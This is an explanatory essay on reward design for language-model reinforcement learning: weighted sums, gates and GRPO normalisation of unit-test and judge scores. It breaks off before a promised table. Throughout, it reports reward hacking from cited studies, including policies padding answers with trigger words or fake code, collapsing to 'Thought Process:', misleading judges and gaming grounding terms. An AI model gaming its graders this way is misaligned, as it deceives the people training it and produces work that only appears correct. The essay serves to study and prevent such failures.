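# Combining a learned judge with a unit test in one training reward: weighted sums, gates, thresholds and lexicographic rules

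## The two graders and the reward they produce

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes responses to prompts, a grader scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be an ordinary program. For a coding task, the program runs the model's code on some inputs and checks whether the outputs are correct. The grader can also be a second language model, which reads the code and scores it much as a human reviewer might.

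Developers often use both graders at once, but the training update requires one number per response, so they have to combine the two grades. The simplest way is a weighted sum, which gives some points for passing the test and some for the second model's score. Whether that works well depends on what the two graders return, how each goes wrong, and what the second is meant to measure.

### What a check and a judge return

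A *check* (or *test*) is a deterministic grader that returns pass (t = 1) or fail (t = 0). *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual forms: an exact match of a number or string, a unit test, or a symbolic comparison that accepts algebraically equivalent answers. A unit-test suite calls the submitted function on prepared inputs and compares each output with the expected one. In the simplest version, it returns 1 only if every comparison succeeds, so a function that fails one case out of fifty gets the same 0 as an empty submission.

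A *judge* is a learned grader that returns a graded score, written j. The first of two common kinds, the reward model, learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labelled "preferred". Its training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where r is the model's score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a developer has to rescale the score before adding it to a 0-or-1 test result.

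The other kind is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions in its prompt. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a feature the company is retiring, describes a simple setup. The developer writes the instructions and sets a score range, such as 0 to 1. The system clips scores to that range and counts a non-numeric reply as 0. We assume j lies between 0 and 1 for both kinds.

Suppose we prompt the model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and it writes four responses. Response A passes the tests and gets 0.4 from the judge. B passes and gets 0.7, C fails and gets 0.95, and D fails and gets 0.2.

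### From scores to an update

The model in training goes by the name of *policy*, because for any prompt it defines a probability distribution over responses. A widely used method for updating it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It works like this:

1. Take one prompt and sample several responses from the policy. Each response is a *rollout*, and together they form a *group*. (The DeepSeekMath training run used 64 per question.)
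2. Score every rollout. The score is its reward, r.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*: (r − mean) / standard deviation.
5. Adjust the policy's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The size of the advantage sets the strength of the push, and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout gets the same one.

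Two other mechanisms keep the policy from changing too much at once. One limits how much each update can gain by changing a token's probability. The other is a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. Older methods train a separate network to predict the expected reward for a prompt. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so each reward matters only relative to the other rewards for the same prompt.

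With the test alone as the reward, the four median functions get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.58. The worked examples in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) imply the sample convention, which divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the group size. A and B get an advantage of +0.87, and C and D get −0.87. With the judge alone, the advantages are −0.49 for A, +0.42 for B, +1.17 for C and −1.10 for D. The judge's reward therefore pushes the policy away from A, which works, and most strongly towards C, which fails.

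If all the responses had passed, or all had failed, every test reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. Such a *uniform group* contributes nothing to the update. This is a large part of the reason to add a judge, whose scores still differ when the test results don't. Dividing by the standard deviation also turns small differences into large advantages when the rewards in a group are close together, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

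### How each grader goes wrong

If we run the test suite on C again, C will fail again. The verdict is repeatable, but that doesn't make it right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, gives the example of the answers "1/2" and "0.5". They are equal, but a checker that compares strings may accept one and reject the other every time. A *false fail* is a right response that a grader rejects, and a *false pass* is a wrong response that a grader accepts. Unit tests with thin coverage produce false passes. For example, a median function that never sorts its input will pass if every test list is already in order.

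Repeating the check does not remove such errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that most robustness experiments corrupt rewards at random, whereas the faults of a deployed test suite persist in particular tasks. These faults are much more common in some checks than in others.

A judge can also have consistent faults, and its scores vary from run to run. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to pick the better of two responses, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. He also shuffled the order of the two responses between runs, and one of the judges tended to prefer whichever came first, so some of the variation may come from that consistent bias.

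Much of the scatter comes from temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's choice of words is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites rerun studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Yagubyan still found some inconsistency at temperature 0.

Averaging a judge's repeated scores handles their scatter rather well. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of the five scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the rank correlation between the average score and the true level stayed at about 0.88 throughout.

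Averaging repeated scores doesn't remove *shared bias*, an error that recurs whenever the judge grades a certain kind of response. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded student essays at least three times each. Repetition made the scores stable but didn't bring them to human-level accuracy. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores.

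This kind of harshness may do little damage under GRPO. If a judge takes 0.1 off every response's score, the group mean also falls by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same. The deduction would matter a lot under a rule with a fixed pass mark. Under GRPO, a bias is more worrying when it favours some responses in a group over others for a reason unrelated to quality.

To see why random errors are more forgiving, take a grader that returns 0 or 1 and write p for its false-pass rate and q for its false-fail rate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, start from the expected reward of a response whose true grade is c:

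expected reward = p + (1 − p − q)·c

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, wrong responses earn 0.1 on average and right ones earn 0.8. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but right responses still earn more on average as long as p + q < 1. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant p and leaves a weaker version of the correct signal. Similarly, a graded judge whose errors average zero may rank the responses in one group incorrectly, but its errors cancel over many groups.

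All of this assumes that a grader's chance of error depends only on whether the response is correct. Cai and colleagues say that real graders can violate this assumption, for instance when a stock phrase raises the chance of a false pass. Training a policy is a very efficient way to find such phrases.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) introduced two kinds of error into an exact answer checker for long sums with decimals. When they flipped 20% or 50% of verdicts at random, training mostly slowed down and ended near the same accuracy. Then they made the checker accept any response that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", the policy learned to open with the word and still did the arithmetic, but accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. With "python", the policy learned to write imitation code and made-up output, and accuracy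 fell to 0.6% because the imitation code replaced the working-out. Once nearly every response contains the chosen word, nearly every response passes, and the reward no longer separates right sums from wrong ones.

Egashira and colleagues planted those words, but the same thing has happened with weaknesses that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to approve responses that opened with a reasoning phrase, and about 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:". This is *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises but task performance doesn't. Random error gives the policy no pattern to learn, but Gupta and Joshi add that it can also lower final accuracy when there is a fixed training budget or a KL penalty.

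### Two jobs for a judge

A judge used alongside a unit test can either estimate whether the response is correct, which the test also measures, or grade something the test ignores, such as whether the code is readable.

Tao and colleagues give their judge the first job. On their maths problems, rule-based checks often reject correct answers because of their format, so they add a reward model that recognises many of those answers but also gives high scores to a fair number of wrong ones. In this setup both grades measure the same quantity, so when they disagree, at least one is wrong. The 0.95 for response C is then some evidence of a false fail by the test. Perhaps the suite compares printed text, and C printed "2.0" where the suite expected "2".

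If the judge grades readability, the same 0.95 is not evidence that C works. C may be a clear, well-commented function that mishandles lists of even length. Both grades can be accurate, so improving either grader won't remove the disagreement. The combination rule here encodes a preference about how much readability, if any, should make up for code that doesn't work. Most people who want a median function would not want readability to make up for that at all.

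So the right rule for combining the graders depends on what the judge measures. If it measures correctness, the choice depends on how often each grader is wrong and whether the policy can learn to cause those errors. If it measures something else, the developer has to decide how much that quality matters relative to correctness before considering error rates.

The two jobs can overlap. Sunkavalli found that when a judge scored several qualities of an essay in a single call, the scores all reflected a common impression, which psychologists call a halo. Asking for each quality in a separate call halved the effect. That result concerns essays, but a readability score for code could plausibly reflect the judge's impression, right or wrong, of whether the code works.

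### Three rules

The weighted sum uses a fixed weight w between 0 and 1:

r = w·t + (1 − w)·j

An example in OpenAI's guide uses w = 0.5, which averages an exact-match score for an email address and a similarity score for a name.

A *gate* pays one reward only if another condition holds. In the version that matters most here, judge points depend on a passed test:

r = w·t + (1 − w)·j if t = 1, and r = 0 if t = 0

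Liu and colleagues write the general form, in which any reward can wait on another one reaching a threshold.

A *lexicographic rule* sorts responses the way a dictionary sorts words, by the first letter and then by the second:

rank by t; among responses with the same t, rank by j

A lexicographic rule has no weight w. It ranks responses but doesn't give them the numerical rewards GRPO needs, so a developer who wants this ranking still has to choose rewards that preserve it.

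For the four median functions at w = 0.3, response A earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 under the weighted sum, and C earns 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The full set looks like this:

| Response | Test t | Judge j | Weighted sum | Gate | Lexicographic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.58 (third) | 0.58 (second) | second |
| B | 1 | 0.70 | 0.79 (first) | 0.79 (first) | first |
| C | 0 | 0.95 | 0.665 (second) | 0 (joint last) | third |
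| D | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 (last) | 0 (joint last) | last |

All three rules rank B first, but they differ on C. The weighted sum ranks C above A even though A passes its tests, which a large enough w would prevent. The gate gives C and D the same minimum reward. The lexicographic rule ranks C below both passing responses but above D.

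## When judge points outweigh a failed test

At w = 0.3, the weighted sum ranked median function C, which fails its tests, above A, which passes them. Some algebra gives the exact condition for this. Take a failing response with judge score j_f and a passing response with judge score j_p. The failing one earns (1 − w)·j_f, and the passing one earns w + (1 − w)·j_p. The failing one therefore comes out ahead when

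j_f − j_p > w/(1 − w)

The right-hand side, which we can call k, is the number of judge points a passed test is worth. It is 0.43 at w = 0.3, 1 at w = 0.5, and 9 at w = 0.9. C's judge score is 0.55 higher than A's, so C overtakes A when k is below 0.55, or equivalently when w is below about 0.355. C also overtakes B if w is below 0.2.

An *inversion* occurs when a failing response outranks a passing one. If judge scores stay between 0 and 1, no lead can exceed 1, so any w above 0.5 rules out inversions because it makes k larger than 1. Raw reward-model scores are unbounded, so a large enough lead can outweigh the test whatever weight the developer picks. Rescaling the scores within each group would bound them, but it would also make the exchange rate vary between groups.

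### Above the group average

Under GRPO, how each response's reward compares with the group's average matters more than the order of any two responses. At w = 0.3, the four median functions have a mean reward of 0.54, which gives C, the broken function, an advantage of +0.43 and A, a working one, only +0.13. The update therefore reinforces C more strongly than A.

Raising w to 0.4 puts A back above C, but C's reward stays above the mean until w reaches about 0.44. If w falls below about 0.245, A's advantage turns negative and the update pushes the policy away from working code. *GDEPO* (2026) includes a general proof that correct responses can get negative advantages under a composite reward.

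A failing response's reward exceeds its group's average when its judge score exceeds the group's mean judge score by more than k times the share of rollouts that pass. If only one rollout in 64 passes, a failing response needs a judge score just 0.14 above the mean to get a positive advantage, even at w = 0.9. If no rollout passes, w has no effect, because the test adds zero to every reward and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 − w. So a large w keeps failing responses below passing ones, but on hard prompts the judge scores still determine most of what the policy learns.

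Letting judge points outweigh a failed test may be fine if the judge is good at spotting which failed attempts came closest. It's a problem if the judge's score depends mostly on something else.

### Trading passes for judge points

A weight above 0.5 also doesn't stop the policy from giving up some passes to gain judge points. Averaged over many responses, the reward is w times the pass rate plus (1 − w) times the mean judge score. Now suppose the policy picks up a habit that raises the mean judge score by Δj and lowers the pass rate by Δp. The habit increases the average reward whenever

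Δj > k·Δp

At w = 0.7, k is 2.33, so a habit that adds 0.3 to the judge's score on every response would offset a drop of almost 13 percentage points in the pass rate. Long explanatory comments could have both effects if the judge gives them extra points and they sometimes push the code past the length limit. The policy can drift this way even if no failing response outranks a passing one. Raising w reduces the drop that the same gain can offset, to about 3 points at w = 0.9, but the gain still offsets some drop as long as w is below 1.

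### Noise in the judge's score

So far we've treated each judge score as fixed. Suppose instead that a judge's score for a response varies around some average q with standard deviation σ, and that the errors are Gaussian and independent. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation σ√2. For a failing response with average score q_f and a passing one with average score q_p, the chance of an inversion is

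Φ((q_f − q_p − k)/(σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

Suppose A and C from the earlier example have average judge scores of 0.40 and 0.95, and σ is 0.2. At w = 0.4, A's pass is worth 0.67 judge points, which is more than C's average lead of 0.55, so A gets the higher reward on average. The formula still gives C a 34% chance of getting the higher reward in any one grading. If the two responses had equal average scores, that chance would be about 1% at the same weight.

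In these numbers, a noisy score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the grading system clips scores to that range, a w above 0.5 still rules out inversions, no matter how large the noise is.

### The luckiest of many responses

A group contains many responses, and each failing one is another chance for a large error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on picking the best of several sampled responses, states the classical result we need. The largest of n independent Gaussian errors is, on average, at most

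σ√(2 ln n)

and the bound gets tighter as n grows. With σ = 0.2 and n = 64, the group size in the DeepSeekMath run, it comes to 0.2 × 2.88, or about 0.58. (At this group size the bound is a bit high. The true expected maximum is nearer 0.47.)

So if all the responses have the same average score, a pass has to be worth about 0.58 judge points to offset the largest error in any response's favor, which requires a w of about 0.37. With just two such responses, the passing one needs no margin to win on average.

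The effect is strongest on a hard prompt. Say that one rollout passes and 63 fail, that all 64 have the same average judge score, and that σ is 0.2. The chance that the pass loses to at least one failing response is much higher than the chance that it loses to a particular one:

| Weight w | Value of a pass, k | Chance of losing to one given failing response | Chance of losing to at least one of 63 |
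|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 19% | 84% |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 6.5% | 57% |
| 0.37 | 0.58 | 2% | 31% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.02% | under 1% |

Setting k at the bound still leaves a 31% chance of an inversion, because the judge may also score the passing response too low. The required k grows slowly with group size. With 1,024 responses, the bound is 0.74, or a w of about 0.43.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses best-of-N selection, in which a system samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. When the true reward is 0 or 1 and the judge adds Gaussian error, the selected response becomes more likely to be right as N grows, though slowly. Extra sampling produces more wrong answers that the judge overrates by chance, but it also produces more right answers, some of which the judge overrates too.

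GRPO is even less sensitive to errors, since it uses every response in the group instead of keeping only the top one. Independent errors largely cancel over many groups, but a bias that recurs across groups does not.

### Errors with heavy tails

The largest error grows slowly when errors are Gaussian because Gaussian tails thin out quickly. A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces extreme values more often, because the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. For example, if the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³, the largest of n errors grows roughly like the cube root of n. Going from 64 responses to 1,024 then multiplies the largest error by about 2.5, against 1.3 for Gaussian errors, so a value of k chosen for small groups soon becomes too small.

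Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out how this affects optimisation. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.) They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the error. They then look only at responses whose measured reward is above a threshold, and raise the threshold.

If X is independent of V and has a light enough tail, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining responses rises without limit. If X is heavy-tailed and V has a much lighter tail, the average true value falls back to what it was without selection. This happens because a very high score can come from a very large error or a very large true value, and with these tails the error is far more likely to be the cause.

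A KL penalty doesn't fix this. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence, which the penalty uses to measure drift, stays arbitrarily small. It does this by producing extreme responses very rarely. With the same 1/x³ tail, a policy that gets rewards above 1,000 just 1% of the time adds at least 10 to its average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead gets rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses, it still adds at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003.

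Kwa and colleagues tested two actual judges, both open reward models. On tens of thousands of sampled texts, the scores looked roughly Gaussian in most cases, though one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but those they found offered tiny gains and required an enormous KL divergence. They didn't search every possible text, and later judges may behave differently.

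A judge whose scores stay between 0 and 1 can't have this problem, because no error can be larger than 1. Clipping the scores is therefore an easy way to prevent it. Kwa and colleagues point out that if the true value itself has rare extremes, as with an agent that trades stocks, clipping hides the outcomes that matter most. Readability doesn't seem to have such extremes.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The judge adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of responses within one standard deviation of average, and scores all other responses perfectly. Its errors have no bias at any quality level and no heavy tails. Yet the average true value of the selected responses stays within one standard deviation of the overall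 average however high the threshold goes, because nearly all of the very high scores come from noise on responses in that middle range.

A code judge could plausibly score working code accurately but be erratic about code that almost works. The highest scores may then go to code that almost works. A σ measured over all responses would not reveal this difference in accuracy.

### What training does to the judge's errors

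The formulas above assume the distribution of errors is fixed. Training changes it, because the policy moves towards the kinds of response the judge overrates. Errors that looked random across the original policy's responses can become a constant bias across the trained policy's.

Tao and colleagues recorded this in runs that used a reward model and no test. They trained on several sets of maths problems and tracked mean reward and accuracy on MATH500, a standard maths benchmark. One training set contained problems whose sampled solutions had failed an automatic answer checker, often because the answers come in flexible formats. On that set, mean reward climbed from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps and passed 40 by step 150. Accuracy on MATH500 was about 0.75 at step 50, below 0.2 at step 100 and practically zero at step 150.

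Mixing easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify problems only delayed the failure. Accuracy reached about 0.8 at step 100, then fell to nearly zero by step 150 while the reward kept rising. On two sets of easy-to-verify problems, the reward rose more slowly and accuracy stayed between 0.75 and 0.8. The reward model was probably more reliable on these sets because it was trained on verifiable problems.

With the reward on its raw scale, a pass would have to be worth more than 25 points to match the gain in those first 100 steps. By the exchange-rate formula, that requires a w above 0.96. The problem sets that collapsed are also the ones on which rollouts often fail the check. When every rollout fails, a weighted sum reduces to the judge alone at any weight, so adding a test with a moderate w would probably have given little protection on those prompts.

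The collapse took time, though. In their main results, Tao and colleagues report 79.6% on MATH500 for a policy trained on hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone. That figure presumably comes from a checkpoint before the collapse, which suggests that a developer who watches a separate accuracy measure could stop training in time.

A stronger judge is only a partial fix. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large model as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and graded the results with the large model. With judges that gave a score straight away, most policies eventually earned the maximum score from the judge used in training, while their scores from the large model fell. Larger judges of this kind delayed the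 decline and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

Training against judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that the large judge also rated highly. But when the researchers read the most successful policy's outputs, they found that it had learned responses that misled both judges. The large judge shared the small judge's errors, so even the independent measurement kept rising.

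The study also shows why it's hard to choose k in advance. After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the large model about equally well on a fixed set of responses, but training with them produced very different policies. A developer who estimates σ on responses from before training is measuring the judge's error on text that differs from what the policy will soon write.

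### A search agent that earned points for wrong answers

The experiments above didn't combine a judge with a test. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run with a reward that added correctness to several measures of good behaviour. The policy was a search agent, a language model that answers questions by sending queries to a search tool and reading the results. Its reward was

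F1 + w_g·grounding − w_c·cost − w_r·redundancy − w_a·invalid actions

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how well the answer's words match the retrieved passages. The three penalties apply to the number of searches, near-duplicate queries and malformed tool calls. Simple rules computed all of these from the transcript, without a learned judge. But the reward was still a weighted sum, and the agent could earn grounding points and avoid penalties whether or not its answer was right.

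At step 500, the agent's exact-match score on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. At step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%, but the exact-match score had dropped to about 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

This looks like the trade described earlier. The weight on correctness was 1, so if F1 fell by about as much as exact match, the agent lost roughly 0.07 in reward per response. Any change in behaviour that gained more than 0.07 from other parts of the reward would outweigh that loss. Grounding points are easier to earn than points for correctness, since an agent can get them by copying its answer from a retrieved passage, even one about the wrong thing.

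Verma is partly right to conclude that the reward's structure is at fault and that changing the weights would only move the problem elsewhere. If every behaviour term is bounded, a large enough weight on correctness guarantees that a fully correct answer beats a fully wrong one, just as w above 0.5 does for a bounded judge. But the agent could still collect behaviour points on questions it can't answer, where those may be the only points available.

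The evidence is rather thin. It comes from one project, and Verma scored early checkpoints on only about 36 questions per dataset. He estimates that a score near 50% on so few questions has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. If the two exact-match figures come from those small sets, the size of the fall is uncertain even after averaging over several datasets. In a later comparison, a linear reward did worse than his preferred design but didn't collapse, so the sum alone can't explain what happened at step 1,302.

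### Code quality without a learned judge

A weighted sum can also work quite well. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, trained three small language models on 200 Python problems with this reward:

0.2·format + 0.3·correctness + 0.5·quality

Correctness is the share of hidden unit tests that the code passes. The quality score comes from static analysers, programs that inspect code without running it and report problems such as unused variables, missing type annotations and unsafe system calls. Each problem adds between 0.5 and 10 to a total W, depending on its severity, and the score is 1/(1 + W).

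When two programs have the same format score, passing all the tests offsets a quality gap of up to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A program with no reported problems has a quality of 1, and one with two low-severity problems (W = 2) has a quality of 0.33. That gap of 0.67 exceeds 0.6, so a program with no reported problems that fails every test earns a higher reward than one that passes them all but has two minor faults.

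Two of the three models didn't follow this pattern. Compared with a control model trained without the quality term, Qwen 2.5 3B gained 0.112 in quality, and its correctness rose from 0.567 to 0.690. Llama 3.2 3B gained 0.035 in quality with hardly any change in correctness. Human evaluators also preferred the quality-trained Qwen's code, choosing it in 78.6% of 159 blind comparisons.

Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that the quality term caused no loss of correctness, but their results for the third model, OLMo 2 1B, contradict this. Its quality score rose by 0.073 while its correctness fell from 0.305 to 0.217. At these weights, that trade-off raises the total reward, because the quality gain adds 0.037 and the loss of correctness subtracts 0.026. OLMo was also the smallest and weakest of the three models, and for a model that rarely solves the problem, tidying the code may be the easier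 way to increase its reward. With only one reported comparison per model, the result could also be due to chance.

The study offers only limited reassurance about a noisy judge. The analysers give the same program the same score every time, so σ is zero, and their scores are bounded. They also make different mistakes from a language model. A comment claiming that the function handles every edge case doesn't change the number of unused variables, but it might well raise a learned judge's score. The Qwen and Llama results suggest that rewarding both quality and correctness need not hurt correctness, even at a k of 0.6. They don't show how reliable a learned judge would be at the same weight, especially after the policy has had a few hundred steps to learn which comments raise the judge's score.

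## How group normalisation changes the effective weights

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which changes how much each grader counts. At w = 0.9, a passed test is worth nine judge points before this division. If every response in a group gets the same test result, the division cancels the judge's weight of 0.1, and only the judge's scores determine the advantages.

### The weight cancels in a uniform group

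Suppose the policy writes four median functions that all pass the tests, and the judge scores them 0.70, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.70. At w = 0.9, the rewards are 0.970, 0.972, 0.968 and 0.970. Their standard deviation is only 0.0014 in the population convention, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size. The advantages are therefore 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. (In the sample convention of the earlier examples, ±1.41 becomes ±1.22.)

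For comparison, a group with two passes, two fails and equal judge scores gets advantages of +1 and −1 when normalised by the population standard deviation. The advantages of a pass and a fail therefore differ by 2, while those of the functions with judge scores of 0.72 and 0.68 differ by 2.83. So the update separates two working functions more strongly than working code from broken code, even though the two functions' judge scores differ by only 0.04. Running the judge again might well reverse their order.

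We have already seen that w has no effect when every rollout fails. The same is true when every rollout passes, because w·t is again a constant and drops out with the mean. What remains of each reward is (1 − w)(j − mean j), and the standard deviation is (1 − w) times the standard deviation of the judge scores. The factor 1 − w cancels:

advantage = (j − mean j) / (standard deviation of j)

A weight of 0.5 and a weight of 0.99 give the same update. The judge alone determines it.

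Most implementations add a small constant, ε, to the standard deviation. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that the formula is 0/0 when all the rewards are identical, and that ε makes the result zero. ε has very little effect when the rewards are close but not identical. With ε at 10⁻⁶, a common default, w would have to reach about 0.99993 before ε was as large as the spread of rewards in our four-function example.

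Small groups and coarse scores can make the effect worse. With two rollouts, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, works out the advantages for eight rollouts when seven rewards tie and one is a single step higher. The rollout with the higher reward gets +2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the step. The advantages are the same when one rollout passes a test and seven fail it.

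*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when a test is the only reward, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, so the update shrinks to zero as the group's test results become uniform. If a judge is added at any weight below 1, the update no longer shrinks to zero as the test results become uniform.

### The judge's share of the update

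In a mixed group, the judge counts for less than w suggests. If the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the test results, the variance of the weighted sum is

w²·p(1 − p) + (1 − w)²·σ²

where p is the pass rate on the prompt and σ is now the whole spread of the judge's scores for that prompt, including real differences in quality as well as noise. The first term comes from the test and the second from the judge. With w = 0.9, σ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the test contributes 0.2025 and the judge 0.0001, which is a share of about 0.05%. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes the same effect: when rewards are on different scales, summing them before normalisation shrinks the influence of the one that varies less.

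The judge's share rises to 0.26% at p = 0.95 and to 100% at p = 1. But the figure for p = 0.95 is rather misleading, because it describes the rewards before GRPO divides them. The chance that a group of G rollouts is uniform is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each of eight rollouts independently passes the unit test with probability p, the chance that all eight get the same test result is under 1% at p = 0.5 and about 66% at p = 0.95. When they do, the judge accounts for 100% of the differences in a weighted-sum reward within the group.

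GRPO also gives uniform groups as much influence as any other. *Many Right Answers* proves that the squared advantages in a group add up to G − 1, however small the differences between rewards, as long as they are large compared with ε. Measured by squared advantages, the judge accounts for less than 1% of the update at a pass rate of p = 0.5 and about 66% at p = 0.95, even though w = 0.9 in both cases. The judge, and any noise in its scores, therefore gains influence as the model improves. Its influence is also large at p = 0.05, where most groups fail throughout.

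Group normalisation effectively gives each group a hidden weight. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, writes this weight as 1/σ_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and warns that it can distort training when the reward scales encode priorities. With the numbers above, the weight is about 2.2 for a group that is half passes and 100 for a uniform group.

### When amplification does harm

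Division can be useful when all eight functions work and the judge ranks their readability correctly, because the developer added the judge so that the model would learn from that ranking. But it also enlarges score differences that are mostly noise.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a reward as true quality plus noise with variance τ². Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives every group unit variance, of which noise makes up τ²/(Var(quality) + τ²). If noise and true quality both have a standard deviation of 0.1 within a group, noise makes up half the variance. If training then makes the responses more alike and the standard deviation of true quality falls to 0.03, noise makes up 92%, but the advantages are as large as before.

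Two other papers seem to disagree about low-variance prompts. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) presents the larger advantages of these prompts as making training more stable. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the squared error of the estimated gradient that grows as the reward's variance shrinks. Halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound if everything else stays the same. I think the two views mostly apply to different graders.

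A small spread in a judge's scores may be only noise, unlike a small spread in an exact test's results, which reflects real differences.

Li and colleagues tested the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, with a reward model as the only grader. Removing the division raised the trained model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of ArenaHard, another benchmark. It made little difference on maths problems with an exact pass-or-fail reward. We would expect this pattern if noise were the cause. However, they trained only one model per method, and removing the division also changes how much each prompt counts, so noise may not explain the whole gain.

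Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this more directly by training language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing. It could also earn up to 0.1 points per task for predicting what it would observe next, so the reward for success was at least 100 times the reward for prediction.

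Every ALFWorld run that used the prediction reward and divided advantages by the group's standard deviation collapsed. When all the attempts in a group failed, only the small reward terms still varied, and the division enlarged them. The agents learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly, and their success rate fell to about zero. Cutting the prediction reward to a tenth of its size left the enlarged advantages at about ±7, and the run still collapsed. Removing the division gave a success rate of 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for a baseline with no prediction reward.

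The prediction reward was exact, so the collapse came from reward hacking, not noise. Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, which the agent couldn't influence. Training no longer collapsed, but the success rate was only 23.4%, less than half the baseline. Random errors may cancel over enough groups, but this run had only 150 steps.

Most of these variants were run only once, with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Wang's software also normalised over as many as 200 individual steps at once, which allowed advantages as large as about 14. The limit for a group of eight whole responses is 2.47, so judge noise would probably do less damage in an ordinary GRPO run.

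### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in January 2026, changes the order of the steps:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
3. Normalise the totals across the whole batch of prompts.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. The first rollout earns neither reward. If the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it earns both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases. Before the batch step, GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so earning both rewards produces a larger advantage than earning one.

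At equal weights, GDPO can't separate three rollouts whose first rewards are (1, 1, 0) and second rewards are (0, 0, 1), although the paper claims it can. The two rewards sum to 1 in every rollout, so their normalised values are opposite and cancel when added.

Their tool-calling experiment used a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1, with four rollouts per question. These are averages over five runs on a standard function-calling benchmark:

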